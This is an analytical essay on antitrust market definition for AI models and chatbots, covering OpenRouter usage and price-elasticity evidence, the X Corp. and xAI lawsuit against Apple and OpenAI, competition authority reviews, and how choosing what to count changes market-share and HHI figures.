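A large price gap between close substitutes should not last. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, with the same test scores. Even so, closed models processed most of the tokens. The paper's introduction puts the open-weight share consistently below 30%, but its time series rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and falls back to 25% in December. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by staff of OpenRouter and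 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts the share at about a third in late 2025, based on OpenRouter's internal records of more than 100 trillion tokens.

The test scores may not measure qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability over a long task. Customers may also worry about privacy or support when they use an open-weight model. Either explanation would support putting the two kinds of model in separate markets. Customers may instead have been slow to switch, in which case a market drawn from the 2025 figures would be too narrow.

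Customers also chose different models for different work. Late in 2025, Google's models led in just over half of the dozen uses that OpenRouter tracks. Programmers had long preferred Anthropic's models, and moved from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, 4 and 4.5 soon after each release. xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 then took the lead in programming. On a quality scale where the best available model scored above 0.7, the models used for programming averaged 0.51, weighted by tokens, and those used for translation averaged 0.32. Customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation and $0.17 for translation.

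Two models can both have large shares of total use and hardly compete, because customers use them for different tasks. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the use of Anthropic's models, while role-play and casual conversation often made up more than two thirds of DeepSeek's. Customers switched most readily in role-play, where closed models' share of tokens fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% by late in the year, with open-weight models taking the rest. Closed models kept most of the programming work. This supports defining separate markets by use, at least for programming, if sellers can charge programmers different prices.

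The leading models also changed quickly. The ten most used models of December 2025 accounted for about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Anthropic's share peaked at about 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI took share from both after the end of August. Customers switch when a much better or cheaper model appears, but this is weak evidence of how they would respond to a 5% price rise. Some of the turnover came from developers replacing their own models.

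### Where a new model's users come from

Fradkin's *Demand for LLMs* (2025) used OpenRouter data to examine what happened to existing models when a new one arrived. Demirer and colleagues later extended this work. For each release, they plotted the daily tokens of the five most popular models at the time, from 20 days before launch to 20 days after.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell at once and by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet likewise replaced some use of Claude 3.7, although many customers stayed with the older model. By contrast, as use of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model released on 5 February, rose, total use grew with it and no rival's use visibly fell. Grok Code Fast 1 also gained a very large share within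 a week with little effect on use of the leading models, helped by coding apps that offered it for free.

A diversion ratio describes the response to a price rise. In *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026), the ratio from product k to product j is, for a very small rise in k's price,

D = −(change in j's sales) / (change in k's sales)

A release doesn't show how customers would respond to a price rise, so an analyst has to assume that those who left the new model would go back to what they did before. Suppose, with invented numbers that roughly resemble the launch of Claude 3.7, that a new model gains 100 units of use, its predecessor loses 90, rivals lose 5 and the last 5 are new. On that assumption, 90% of the new model's lost sales would go to its predecessor, 5% would go to rivals and 5% would disappear.

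Those ratios are for a single model, but Anthropic sets the prices of both models. If it raised both prices together, only 10 of the 100 units would move away from them, and half of those would go to rivals. The company-level diversion ratio would then be 50%, ten times the figure for the new model alone. An authority assessing a merger between Anthropic and a rival would need the company-level ratio, but a chart of a product launch can hardly show it, because the units involved are too few to distinguish from ordinary daily fluctuations.

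For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same reasoning gives a diversion ratio to rivals close to zero. Its customers would apparently have gone without a model rather than use a rival's, so bringing its rivals under the same owner would do little to make a price rise profitable. But some of the use that was new to OpenRouter may have come from customers who previously bought from Google directly, and the data can't distinguish these customers from people with a new use for a model.

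Growth in overall use can also hide a model's losses to a newcomer. Between August 2025 and February 2026, weekly tokens on OpenRouter tripled, or grew about 4% a week. At that rate, a model that lost a tenth of its use to a newcomer over 20 days would still end the period slightly above where it started. Demirer and colleagues also point out that the charts can be read as substitution only if no other event disturbed demand at the same time and customers chose the new model themselves, rather than being moved automatically from a retired one.

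Customers who upgrade also face a different choice from the one in the hypothetical monopolist test. With new Claude versions, they tended to get a better model for about the same price. They might behave quite differently if every Claude model became 5% more expensive.

### Firms that use several models

Economists call the use of several competing products multi-homing. A customer that already uses several models can move its spending between them without signing a new contract or learning a new system. In the Azure records, the share of firms using only one model in a given month fell from more than 75% in mid-2023 to slightly above 50% two years later. Most firms that used several models sent over 90% of their tokens to one. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of these firms were experimenting.

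*Contested Ground* (Asoni, Farronato and colleagues, 2025) gives a different picture, based on a May 2025 survey of business leaders. Of the 281 who answered the question about models, 80% said their organisation used several and 38% said it used four or more. The invitation went to a Harvard institute's mailing list and 0.5% of recipients took part, so enthusiasts are probably overrepresented. Three of the paper's authors had advised technology companies, including Microsoft, on competition cases.

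The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A firm that buys GPT-4o from Azure and Claude from Amazon counts as using one model in the Azure data and two in the survey. A firm that buys two OpenAI models from Azure counts as using several, although it depends on one developer. The survey also covers chatbots and office assistants, which staff can try without programming. The Azure records better show how firms divide their use between models, but they exclude purchases made elsewhere.

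A second supplier can restrain prices even when it handles few of a firm's requests. A firm that sends 5% of its requests to a second supplier has already agreed terms and connected its software, so it may be able to send far more if its main supplier raises prices. But firms may also use two models together because each does a different part of a job. The Next Web reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, estimated the cost of building a web browser from scratch at a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone. Splitting the job between Cursor's own Composer model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. A buyer who divides work this way might use less of both models if one became more expensive.

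Loyalty also varies by model and by when the customer adopted it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that about 40% of the users who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June, were still using it five months later. Those who adopted these models later left faster. Some DeepSeek users left and then came back, presumably after trying alternatives.

### Estimates of price sensitivity

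An elasticity is hard to estimate when prices don't move. In a typical week, fewer than 2% of closed models' prices changed. Demirer and colleagues therefore turned to open-weight models, which many hosts sell at different prices and reprice more often. They fitted an equation of the form

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + speed, delay and context length + fixed effects

where β is the elasticity. Fixed effects are terms that absorb lasting differences, such as one host's better reputation, and changes that affect all hosts of a model on the same day. What remains is whether a host sells less of a model when its price rises relative to other hosts' prices for that model.

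The estimated price elasticity was −0.55 with controls for the date but not for the model. Adding controls for the model changed it to −1.08, and the strictest version gave −1.11. A host that raised its price for a model by 1% thus lost about 1.1% of its tokens for that model.

Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. They took this as a sign that demand is insensitive to price, but the models also differ in quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 13 times as much per token as Gemini 2.0 Flash but was used roughly one and a half times as much, presumably because many customers thought it was better. The comparison is therefore very little help in predicting what would happen if Anthropic raised its price.

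A newer estimate, from the New York University student thesis *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), also covers closed models. It uses 27 weeks of data from August 2025 to February 2026. Individual models' prices hardly changed, so Lisk combined 53 models into 20 products, each consisting of one developer's flagship, mid-range or cheap models. The average price of a product does change, though sometimes only because customers switch to a cheaper model within it. Lisk used the number and quality of competing products as a statistical instrument to isolate price changes that demand had not caused.

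Lisk's main estimate of the elasticity is −0.78. When one product's price rose by 1%, sales of other products in the same group (open-weight or closed) rose by an average of 0.126%, while sales of products in the other group rose by only 0.008%. For products of equal size, dividing these figures by 0.78 gives rough diversion ratios of 16% to each other product in the same group and 1% to each product in the other group.

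The contrast between the groups is the more reliable finding, since it held up when Lisk excluded weeks in which a product's line-up of models changed. But Lisk tested only that one way of grouping models. Customers might be just as reluctant to move between coding models and role-play models, and the open-weight group accounts for much of the role-play use. The elasticity estimate depends on the assumed share of model use outside OpenRouter. Lisk assumed half, and other assumptions gave noticeably different results.

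| Estimate | Product whose price rises | Elasticity | Sales lost after a 5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | One open-weight model at one host | −1.11 | 5.6% |
| Lisk, half of use outside OpenRouter | One developer's models in one tier | −0.78 | 3.9% |
| Lisk, a third outside | The same | −1.10 | 5.5% |
| Lisk, 60% outside | The same | −1.21 | 6.0% |

When Lisk assumed that two thirds of use took place outside the platform, the statistical model failed, producing estimates in which customers buy more when prices rise.

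### An implausibly narrow market

At a 60% margin, the critical loss for a 5% price rise is 7.7%. Every loss in the table is smaller, so every price rise would be profitable. Taken literally, the estimate from Demirer and colleagues means that a single open-weight model at a single host is a relevant market in which the host is a monopolist. Yet some of these models are sold by more than 20 hosts, all running the same weights, and OpenRouter's customers can switch hosts by changing a setting.

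Sampling error is unlikely to change the result. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −1.54, which corresponds to losses between 3.4% and 7.7%, and only the upper end of that range reaches the critical loss. The assumed margin matters more, because at a margin of 90% the critical loss is 5.3% and the same estimate would fail the test.

The estimate also conflicts with how firms normally set prices. At a seller's most profitable price, the margin equals one divided by the elasticity (ignoring the minus sign), so an elasticity of 1.11 implies a margin of 90%. A host selling a model that anyone can download is unlikely to earn that much. At a 20% margin, the elasticity would have to be 5, and the host would lose about a quarter of its sales if it raised its price by 5%. Lisk's main estimate is below one, which is even harder to explain, because a seller could then raise its price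 and earn more revenue while processing fewer tokens. Lisk suggests that developers keep prices low to attract users and make later switching costly. That could be true of OpenAI or Google, but it is less convincing for a host whose customers can get the same model from another host.

More likely, the measured elasticity for hosts is too close to zero. It reflects daily changes, but many customers check prices or test a new host only every few months. Hosts may also raise prices when their chips are busy and cut them when chips are idle, so high prices coincide with high sales and customers look less price-sensitive than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not remove this problem entirely. They also had token counts only for each model's ten largest hosts, so a host that raised its price and lost nearly all its customers may have dropped out of the data.

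Other flaws could bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Customers can let OpenRouter's software choose the host, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm that compares prices on every request. Small firms that signed up for easy switching are probably also more sensitive to price than a bank with a yearly contract. None of the estimates for hosts cover closed models, which an authority would most want to know about.

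A pricing experiment would measure substitution far better. OpenRouter or a large host could offer randomly chosen customers slightly different prices for several months and record where their requests went. If that isn't possible, an authority could require hosts to provide logs that track the same customers over time, and study periods when a price changed for reasons unrelated to demand, such as the arrival of cheaper chips. Outages also show customers' second choices, although a customer may accept a substitute for an hour that it would not use for a year.

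### The move to cheap models in 2026

American models lost their lead on OpenRouter in 2026. *The AI 'death zone' is here* (Minevich, 2026), a commentary by a technology investor, reports that Chinese developers' models, many of them open-weight, took the top five places in July and carried more than 60% of the platform's tokens, while the American share fell to about 30%, from about 70% a year earlier. The top model also kept changing. MiniMax's M2.5 was first in February (Gülen, 2026, *Chinese AI models hit 61% market share on OpenRouter*), and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 was first in July.

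Estimates of Chinese models' share of usage by American companies alone vary. Park, writing for the news site Forkast, cites a CNBC investigation that found a weekly peak of 46% by early July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites a Bloomberg figure of roughly 60% later that month. Both describe a steep rise from about a tenth or less a year earlier.

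Price is the obvious reason for the shift to open-weight models, but it can't explain all of it, because the newer open-weight models were also better than those of 2025. DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost $0.14 per million input tokens, against $5.00 for GPT-5.5. If customers took a year or more to act on price gaps this large, elasticities based on daily or weekly changes will miss much of their response, and a market that excludes open-weight models will be too narrow for any case that looks several years ahead.

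Use of American models on OpenRouter more than doubled while their share fell from 70% to 30%, so the falling share does not prove that customers left. Lisk counted 3.2 trillion tokens on the platform in a week of late August 2025, and 70% of that would be about 2.2 trillion. By July 2026, the weekly total had passed 20 trillion, and 30% of that is 6 trillion. Much of the cheap models' growth may have come from work that nobody would have paid American prices for, which would make them weaker substitutes than the change in shares suggests. Spending also shifted less than tokens did. Minevich puts Anthropic at about 12% of tokens but roughly half of all spending on the platform.

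Xiaomi's price cut would be a good case to study. The company cut the price of access to its MiMo models by as much as 99% in May 2026, two months before MiMo V2.5 reached first place. Customer-level logs from those weeks could show which models the new users used before, if an analyst could separate the effect of the price cut from the effect of model improvements.

### Customers outside the data

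OpenRouter is a small part of the business market. Its customers used a little over 100 trillion tokens in 2025, about as many as Azure alone processed in one quarter. At an average price of around $1 per million tokens, OpenRouter's usage comes to roughly $100 million. Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses' spending on API access had reached $8.4 billion by mid-2025.

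Most businesses buy directly from developers or through large cloud companies, often on unpublished, negotiated terms. Among the business customers whose spending Ramp tracks, 6.1% of those that paid for AI in July 2026 were paying a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated American business purchases. The large shifts between models seen on OpenRouter had so far reached only a small minority of firms.

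The OpenRouter data omit companies that run open-weight models on their own computers and so limit what hosts can charge. Aubakirova and colleagues note that firms most often run small models themselves, so a fall in small models' share on OpenRouter may mean only that customers have stopped paying someone else to run them.

The largest omission is consumer chatbots, whose users don't pay by the token. RAND (2026) tracked visits to the main American and Chinese chatbot websites in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025, a period that includes the launch of DeepSeek's R1 model. Visit counts can show that a new chatbot is gaining users, but not whether they came from a rival, a search engine or neither. An authority could learn more about switching from payment records, which show when the same person or firm cancels one subscription and starts another. For free users, it would need the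 chatbot companies' own experiments with message limits, which show how many people leave when a company tightens the limit but not where they go.

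## How courts and authorities have drawn AI markets so far

Companies and their customers have already gone to court over AI markets without evidence of this kind. The fullest attempt to define an AI market comes from two of Elon Musk's companies, the social network X Corp. and the AI developer xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. In August 2025 they sued Apple and OpenAI in federal court in Fort Worth, Texas. X Corp. and xAI's *Complaint* (2025) accuses the defendants of protecting two monopolies, Apple's in smartphones and OpenAI's in "generative AI chatbots".

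The dispute concerns a deal that Apple and OpenAI announced in June 2024 to build ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system. ChatGPT was the only chatbot that Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could use to answer questions, though iPhone owners could still install Grok or open it in a browser. The plaintiffs argue that every extra question helps a developer improve its model, so rivals that receive none through Siri fall further behind. To prove that OpenAI is a monopolist, they must first define the market it monopolises.

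### The market in the complaint

X Corp. and xAI define generative AI chatbots as systems that hold human-like conversations in response to a user's prompts and create new content instead of following a script. They count use through a website, a phone app or a device with a chatbot built in. The plaintiffs leave it unclear whether the market includes tokens sold for non-conversational work, such as sorting a firm's files overnight.

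The plaintiffs exclude search engines because these rely on different technology and can't plan a trip, teach someone to code or offer emotional support. They exclude chatbots made for a single industry, such as healthcare, because users want one tool that answers all their questions. They add that the maker of a healthcare chatbot could not easily turn it into a general one, since it would need new data and further training. They also exclude coding assistants and image generators like Midjourney because each serves a single purpose, and scripted chatbots, such as a bank's customer service tool, because these cannot create anything new.

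Most of the plaintiffs' evidence for the boundary is practical signs. They quote an OpenAI strategy document that refers to an "AI chatbot space" and take this to mean that ChatGPT competes only with other chatbots. The phrase suggests that OpenAI's planners thought of chatbots as a category, but a company can plan within a category and still lose customers to products outside it. The plaintiffs also state that the FTC has recognised chatbots as a distinct product market, but they name no case or report. They also reproduce ChatGPT's answers that describe it as an AI chatbot and explain how network effects shape competition. Those answers mostly reflect the text OpenAI trained the model on and are poor evidence of what customers would buy instead.

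The plaintiffs devote one sentence to the hypothetical monopolist test, asserting that a single seller of all chatbots could raise the price slightly without losing enough customers to search engines or non-generative tools to make the increase unprofitable. They don't estimate how many customers would leave or distinguish subscribers from free users. By their own figures, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in 2025 and its mobile app had brought in $2 billion in total, which is less than $3 per user. Most users had evidently paid nothing through the app, and a 5% price increase would not affect them.

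The plaintiffs propose the United States as the geographic market, with the whole world as an alternative. They argue that Americans are most familiar with American chatbots, and that foreign ones perform worse in English because their developers train them on less English text. These arguments could explain why foreign chatbots have few American customers, but not why the market should end at the border, since a Chinese or French chatbot with American users would already count as a seller in an American market. Differences in prices or terms between countries would be better evidence for a national market. OpenAI's alleged share is about the same in both markets, but the choice affects the alleged harm. Apple sells 65% of American smartphones, according to the complaint. If its share is lower elsewhere, a deal limited to iPhones would keep rivals from a smaller part of a worldwide market.

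### Many uses, one product

In their complaint, X Corp. and xAI distinguish chatbots from single-purpose tools by their ability to respond to "the entire spectrum of potential prompts". That range also gives chatbots many competitors. The plaintiffs point out that a single chatbot can check the weather, give directions, edit photos and follow share prices, which each require a separate app on an iPhone. They write that someone who edits photos with a chatbot will stop caring how good a phone's own editing tools are.

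These passages support the claim about smartphones. If chatbots take over the work of apps, people will depend less on their iPhones, which gives Apple a motive to hinder them. But a chatbot that replaces a photo editor competes with photo editors, at least for that use. The plaintiffs' treatment of coding has a similar problem, because they exclude coding assistants as too specialised and then, in the next paragraph, list computer code among the things chatbots produce.

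The two positions are compatible if the constraint runs in one direction. A chatbot may take users from a weather app even though nobody would cancel a chatbot subscription because a weather app had improved. The plaintiffs could also treat chatbots as one-stop shops, like the supermarkets in the US guidelines. They come close to this argument when they say that users want answers to all their prompts, but that doesn't describe a programmer who pays for ChatGPT mainly to write code.

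The number of such customers could decide the outcome. In an invented example, a fifth of subscribers pay mainly for coding help, and 40% of them would switch to a specialised assistant if all chatbots became 5% more expensive. Even if every other subscriber stayed, the single seller would lose 8% of its sales. At a 60% margin, the price rise is unprofitable if the seller loses more than 7.7%, so the economist would have to add coding assistants to the market. If only a tenth of subscribers paid mainly for coding help, the loss would be 4% and the economist could keep the plaintiffs' market boundary.

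Excluding search engines affects the result most. The complaint puts ChatGPT's visits at over 5 billion a month and its share of chatbot web use at about 80%, which implies roughly 6.25 billion visits to all chatbots. If the market also included a hypothetical 10 billion search engine visits, ChatGPT's share would fall to about 31%, well below the level at which US courts find monopoly power. A careful economist would count only searches for which a chatbot is a realistic alternative, and the plaintiffs are right that many chatbot conversations have no equivalent in search.

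The plaintiffs also mention a narrower group, people who use chatbots on smartphones, for whom a desktop computer is no substitute. This group would fit the alleged conduct better, because the deal with Apple affected only Apple's devices. But for the group to be a separate market, a developer would have to be able to charge phone users separately, and a ChatGPT subscription works on both phones and computers. In their formal claims, the plaintiffs rely on the wider chatbot market.

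### The shares alleged

X Corp. and xAI offer several measures of OpenAI's position, all of them from 2024 or the first eight months of 2025.

| Measure | Area | ChatGPT's alleged position |
|---|---|---|
| Share according to an OpenAI executive's testimony, 2024 | United States | 85% |
| Share of web use | United States, similar worldwide | About 80% |
| Share of web use on mobile phones | United States and worldwide | Close to 90% |
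| Share of spending on chatbot apps | Worldwide | Above 90% |
| App downloads by July 2025 | Not stated | 938 million, against 200 million for the next app |

The plaintiffs calculate the revenue share from the $2 billion spent on the ChatGPT app, which they put at 30 times the combined spending on rival apps. If that ratio is exact, ChatGPT's share is about 97%. But the $2 billion is a running total that includes months when few rivals had apps, and it excludes subscriptions bought on a website. ChatGPT's share of app spending may therefore differ from its share of all chatbot revenue.

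All of these figures are above the 70% share that the court considered unusually strong evidence of monopoly power in the ruling Hovenkamp cites. If a jury accepts the plaintiffs' market definition, OpenAI would struggle to argue that its 2025 share was too low to indicate monopoly power. It would do better to dispute the market's boundary or show that rivals could enter and grow.

The complaint contains evidence both for and against high barriers to entry. The plaintiffs list the need for user data, the shortage of chips and researchers, and ChatGPT's fame as obstacles to newcomers. They also say that independent sources consistently rank Grok among the most intelligent chatbots, less than two years after its launch. Grok still had only a few percent of the market, which suggests that winning users was harder than building a good model. The plaintiffs blame the defendants for this, but people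 may just have been used to ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs' one piece of direct evidence of power over price is an OpenAI plan to double the price of its "Plus" subscription over four years. That is about 19% a year, far more than the 5% in the hypothetical monopolist test. They argue that OpenAI could not plan such a rise without power over prices across the market. But the plan may have assumed that the service would improve a great deal, and customers who pay twice as much for a much better product aren't necessarily harmed by a monopoly. Evidence that subscribers had accepted an actual increase without any improvement would be more convincing.

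### From the motions to dismiss to a jury trial

In September 2025, both defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly disputing the claim that their agreement was exclusive. Apple called the agreement "expressly not exclusive" and said it was widely known to be planning partnerships with other chatbots, according to MLex's *Apple moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over OpenAI agreement* (2025). Apple also objected that the plaintiffs were in effect demanding that it work with every chatbot, regardless of quality or safety, according to MacRumors' *Apple Files Motion to Dismiss xAI Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Deal*. OpenAI argued that the plaintiffs' own materials contradicted the claim of exclusivity, according to MLex's *OpenAI moves to dismiss X Corp.'s US antitrust claims over Apple agreement* (2025).

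If the agreement was not exclusive, the defendants could win even under the plaintiffs' market definition. According to CTV News, Apple also told the court that other chatbots remained available through browsers and apps, and that X and Grok ranked high in its App Store charts. The plaintiffs reply that a separate app can't do what an integrated chatbot does. Whether this difference matters to users is partly a question of substitution. An economist could study this by comparing how iPhone owners used rival chatbots before and after the integration.

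Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case on 13 November 2025 (*Judge rules that Apple and OpenAI must face X Corp's lawsuit for now*, 2025). At that stage, a US court assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and decides whether they could support a claim. Pittman wrote that his brief order should not be read as a judgment on the merits and that he would consider factual disputes later. The order therefore does not support the 80% share or the exclusion of search engines.

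The parties next disputed documents that could help define the market. In a February 2026 brief, OpenAI (2026) complained that xAI had handed over no internal documents about the substance of its claims, including the barriers to entry it alleges. OpenAI submitted a declaration by a former finance chief of xAI, who stated that he and Musk discussed business, including Grok's performance relative to competitors' products, only on messaging apps, and that Musk set the messages to delete themselves within a week.

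Authorities use such records to learn which rivals a company watches. The messages would have weakened the proposed market if xAI's managers regularly compared Grok with search engines or coding assistants, and supported it if they looked only at ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The witness now works for OpenAI, so the court has reason to treat his account with care. xAI denied OpenAI's request for an admission, saying it was not currently aware of any such messages. In the same brief, OpenAI's lawyers referred to "the generative AI market" and "the generative AI services market". They were arguing about missing evidence, so this wording concedes nothing, but it shows how easily people use market names without defining what they cover.

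In September 2026 the plaintiffs settled with Apple on undisclosed terms. Pittman permanently dismissed the claims against Apple and left those against OpenAI in place (Katz, 2026, *Elon Musk's X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*). OpenAI asked to see the terms because they might undermine the remaining claims (Law360, *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple*). The court refused, holding that the settlement was not relevant to the case against OpenAI (Law360, *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*). Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, points out that a settlement is not a finding about the market. Constantin adds that the EU's platform rules, which use user numbers instead of a market definition, can cover virtual assistants, but that the Commission has never designated one.

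A jury in Fort Worth will hear the case against OpenAI in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. By then the newest market shares in the complaint will be about a year and a half old. The plaintiffs will need later figures to show that OpenAI's position has lasted, and these may be less favourable to them if rivals have grown since 2025.

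### Two lawsuits by subscribers

In October 2025, ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft in federal court in California. They argued that Microsoft's exclusive agreement to supply OpenAI with computing power had restricted that supply and so raised the price of ChatGPT. The court dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026.

The subscribers' theory involved two products. They alleged that Microsoft restricted the computing power OpenAI could buy, and that this harmed them when they paid for a chatbot. They would have had to show that OpenAI could not get enough computing power elsewhere, and that the shortage made subscriptions more expensive or worse. Market shares for one product could not have proved the step about the other. The claim ended before trial, so it produced no findings of fact about the boundaries of either market.

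The other suit may avoid market definition altogether. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They allege that the companies' leaders reached an illegal agreement through their public support for slower AI development, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. US courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or restrict output, without asking how large a market they affect. If the judge treats the alleged agreement this way, the subscribers will have to prove that it existed but won't have to calculate the companies' market shares.

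If the judge instead weighs the agreement's benefits against its harms, market definition will matter. A market for today's chatbot subscriptions would be an odd choice, since a slowdown would mainly affect models that don't exist yet. A market for frontier research would fit the allegation better. The court would then have to decide which organisations, including developers in China, could have sustained the pace of research without the four defendants.

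### Chatbots beside the search market

The US government's search case against Google shows how a court can deal with AI products just outside a market it has already defined. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search services. Chatbots played little part in that trial but were one of the main subjects of the remedies hearings in spring 2025.

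In his September 2025 remedies decision, Mehta found that many people were using chatbots to look up information they would once have sought from a search engine, but that chatbots had not yet replaced search engines. He kept his definition of the search market and extended the remedy to chatbots to prevent Google from carrying its dominance in search over into generative AI. Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its Gemini app, its search engine, its Chrome browser or Google Assistant.

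Mehta also considered competition from AI companies when deciding how severe the remedy should be. The government had asked him to ban Google from paying phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default. He declined, partly because AI companies had attracted so much money that they were better placed to challenge Google than traditional search companies had been for years. He treated chatbots as a growing constraint on Google but did not count their users when measuring its market share.

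This gives X Corp. and xAI some support, since the court treated chatbots and search engines separately after hearing extensive evidence about both. But Mehta was asking whether chatbots limited a search engine's market power. The Texas case raises the reverse question of whether search engines limit a chatbot's market power, and the answer depends on how much of ChatGPT's use is for looking things up.

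### Deals reviewed without settling a market

Merger authorities have mostly been able to avoid these questions. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined several partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers in 2024 and 2025. It first had to establish that it had the power to intervene. Under the rules in force in 2024, the CMA could review a deal only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the deal passed the "share of supply" test. The test required that the two companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some category of goods or services in the UK, and that the deal increase their share.

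For its share of supply test, the CMA may choose any reasonable description of what the companies sell, such as the supply of AI models to businesses. The description doesn't have to be a relevant market, so the CMA doesn't need to run a price test or predict where customers would go. This makes the test easier to apply to a new industry than a full market definition. It also gives the CMA discretion, because a narrower description usually produces a higher share.

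The CMA applied the test to Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. In September 2024 it concluded that the deal met neither threshold, which put it outside British merger control and prevented further investigation. Amazon sold its own models and access to Anthropic's, but the CMA did not find that the two together reached 25% of any suitable category. The decision concerned only jurisdiction and did not establish that the companies did not compete or that the investment was harmless. An investment in a young developer can easily fall below thresholds based on current sales, even if the developer's next model is likely to be among the best in the world.

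Three other British reviews depended on how much influence the investor had over the developer, so the CMA did not need to determine which models were substitutes for one another. It decided that Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral did not give Microsoft material influence over the company, and it reached the same conclusion about Google's investment in Anthropic. In its review of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, it decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not since gained outright control.

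The CMA went further with Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its technology. The CMA treated this as a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company, and cleared it that September. It found that Inflection accounted for a very small share of British visits to chatbots and had struggled to keep its users. Inflection's share was so small that adding or removing a few rival products from the market would hardly have changed the CMA's conclusion. The CMA could not assume the same in a merger between two leading developers.

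The clearest joint position from authorities also contains no market definition or threshold. In July 2024 the heads of the CMA, the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division and the European commissioner for competition issued a statement on competition in AI products and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many uses. They warned that a few companies might control key inputs such as chips, computing power, data and expertise, that large technology companies could extend their existing power into AI, and that partnerships and investments could help them do so. They recommended fair dealing, interoperability between products and choice for customers, and stressed that each authority would make its own decisions.

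In these cases and reviews, no court has yet tested a market boundary around AI models or chatbots against evidence from both sides. The Fort Worth trial may be the first such test, but the verdict might not reveal how the jury defined the market. If the jurors decide that the deal with Apple never shut rivals out, they can find for OpenAI without agreeing on the market, unless the judge asks them to decide the market's boundary separately.

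## Choosing what to count and computing the index

In their Texas lawsuit, X Corp. and xAI put OpenAI's share of chatbot use at 80% or more. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), a study of token prices, puts OpenAI's share of the market for running language models at 34% for early 2026. LM Market Cap's online *Provider Market Share Tracker* gives 21.6%. All three figures can be correct because they cover different markets and count different things. An authority has to choose what to count before calculating an HHI, and that choice can move the result from under 1,000 to over 7,000.

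### Models, users, visits and dollars

Models on offer are the easiest thing to count. LM Market Cap lists 463 models from 75 providers, of which OpenAI has 100, Google 45 and Alibaba 42. The resulting HHI is 779, equivalent to about 13 equal firms. The tracker lists "Meta" and "meta" as separate firms and puts a few OpenAI models under a second label, and merging those entries would raise the HHI by about 50 points. But counting models gives an unused model the same weight as one with a billion users. If OpenAI withdrew 50 old models that nobody used, its share would fall to 12% and the HHI to about 540. LM Market Cap warns that its shares don't measure adoption or revenue.

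Counting users comes closer to measuring what chatbot companies compete for. Hale (2026) reported ChatGPT's fall below 50% in June, in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*. Sensor Tower data in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026) put ChatGPT at 46.4% with 1.1 billion users, Gemini at 27.7% with 662 million and Claude at 10.3% with 245 million. The date of the fall depends on the data firm, since Apptopia already had ChatGPT at 45.3% of the app market in January (Fortune, 2026).

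Someone who uses three chatbots presumably counts three times in such figures, and someone who opens one twenty times a day counts no more than someone who opens it once a month. Visit counts correct for this but often leave out apps. In September 2026, ChatGPT had 57.4% of web visits to the seven largest chatbots, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). That month it had more than 81% of combined web visits and app sessions at six chatbots, according to an estimate by the firm Graphite in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026).

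Both figures come from data collected by Similarweb, and apps explain most of the difference. *AI Is Much Bigger* reports that mobile apps accounted for 83% of AI sessions worldwide in late 2025. Less than a tenth of ChatGPT's 61 billion sessions in September 2026 were web visits. Counting sessions also has a weakness, because a brief look at an app counts as much as an hour of work. Epoch AI found that ChatGPT's users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in its app in November 2025, against about 11 minutes for Gemini's.

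This choice could matter in the Texas case. The plaintiffs' figure of about 80% of web use fits Momentic's series for mid-2025, but by October 2026 ChatGPT's share of US web visits was 62.9%. US courts have only occasionally found monopoly power at a share that low. An expert for the plaintiffs could still reach 81% by counting worldwide sessions, and an expert for OpenAI could get below 50% by counting users. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) cautions that the data do not fit into a single market share.

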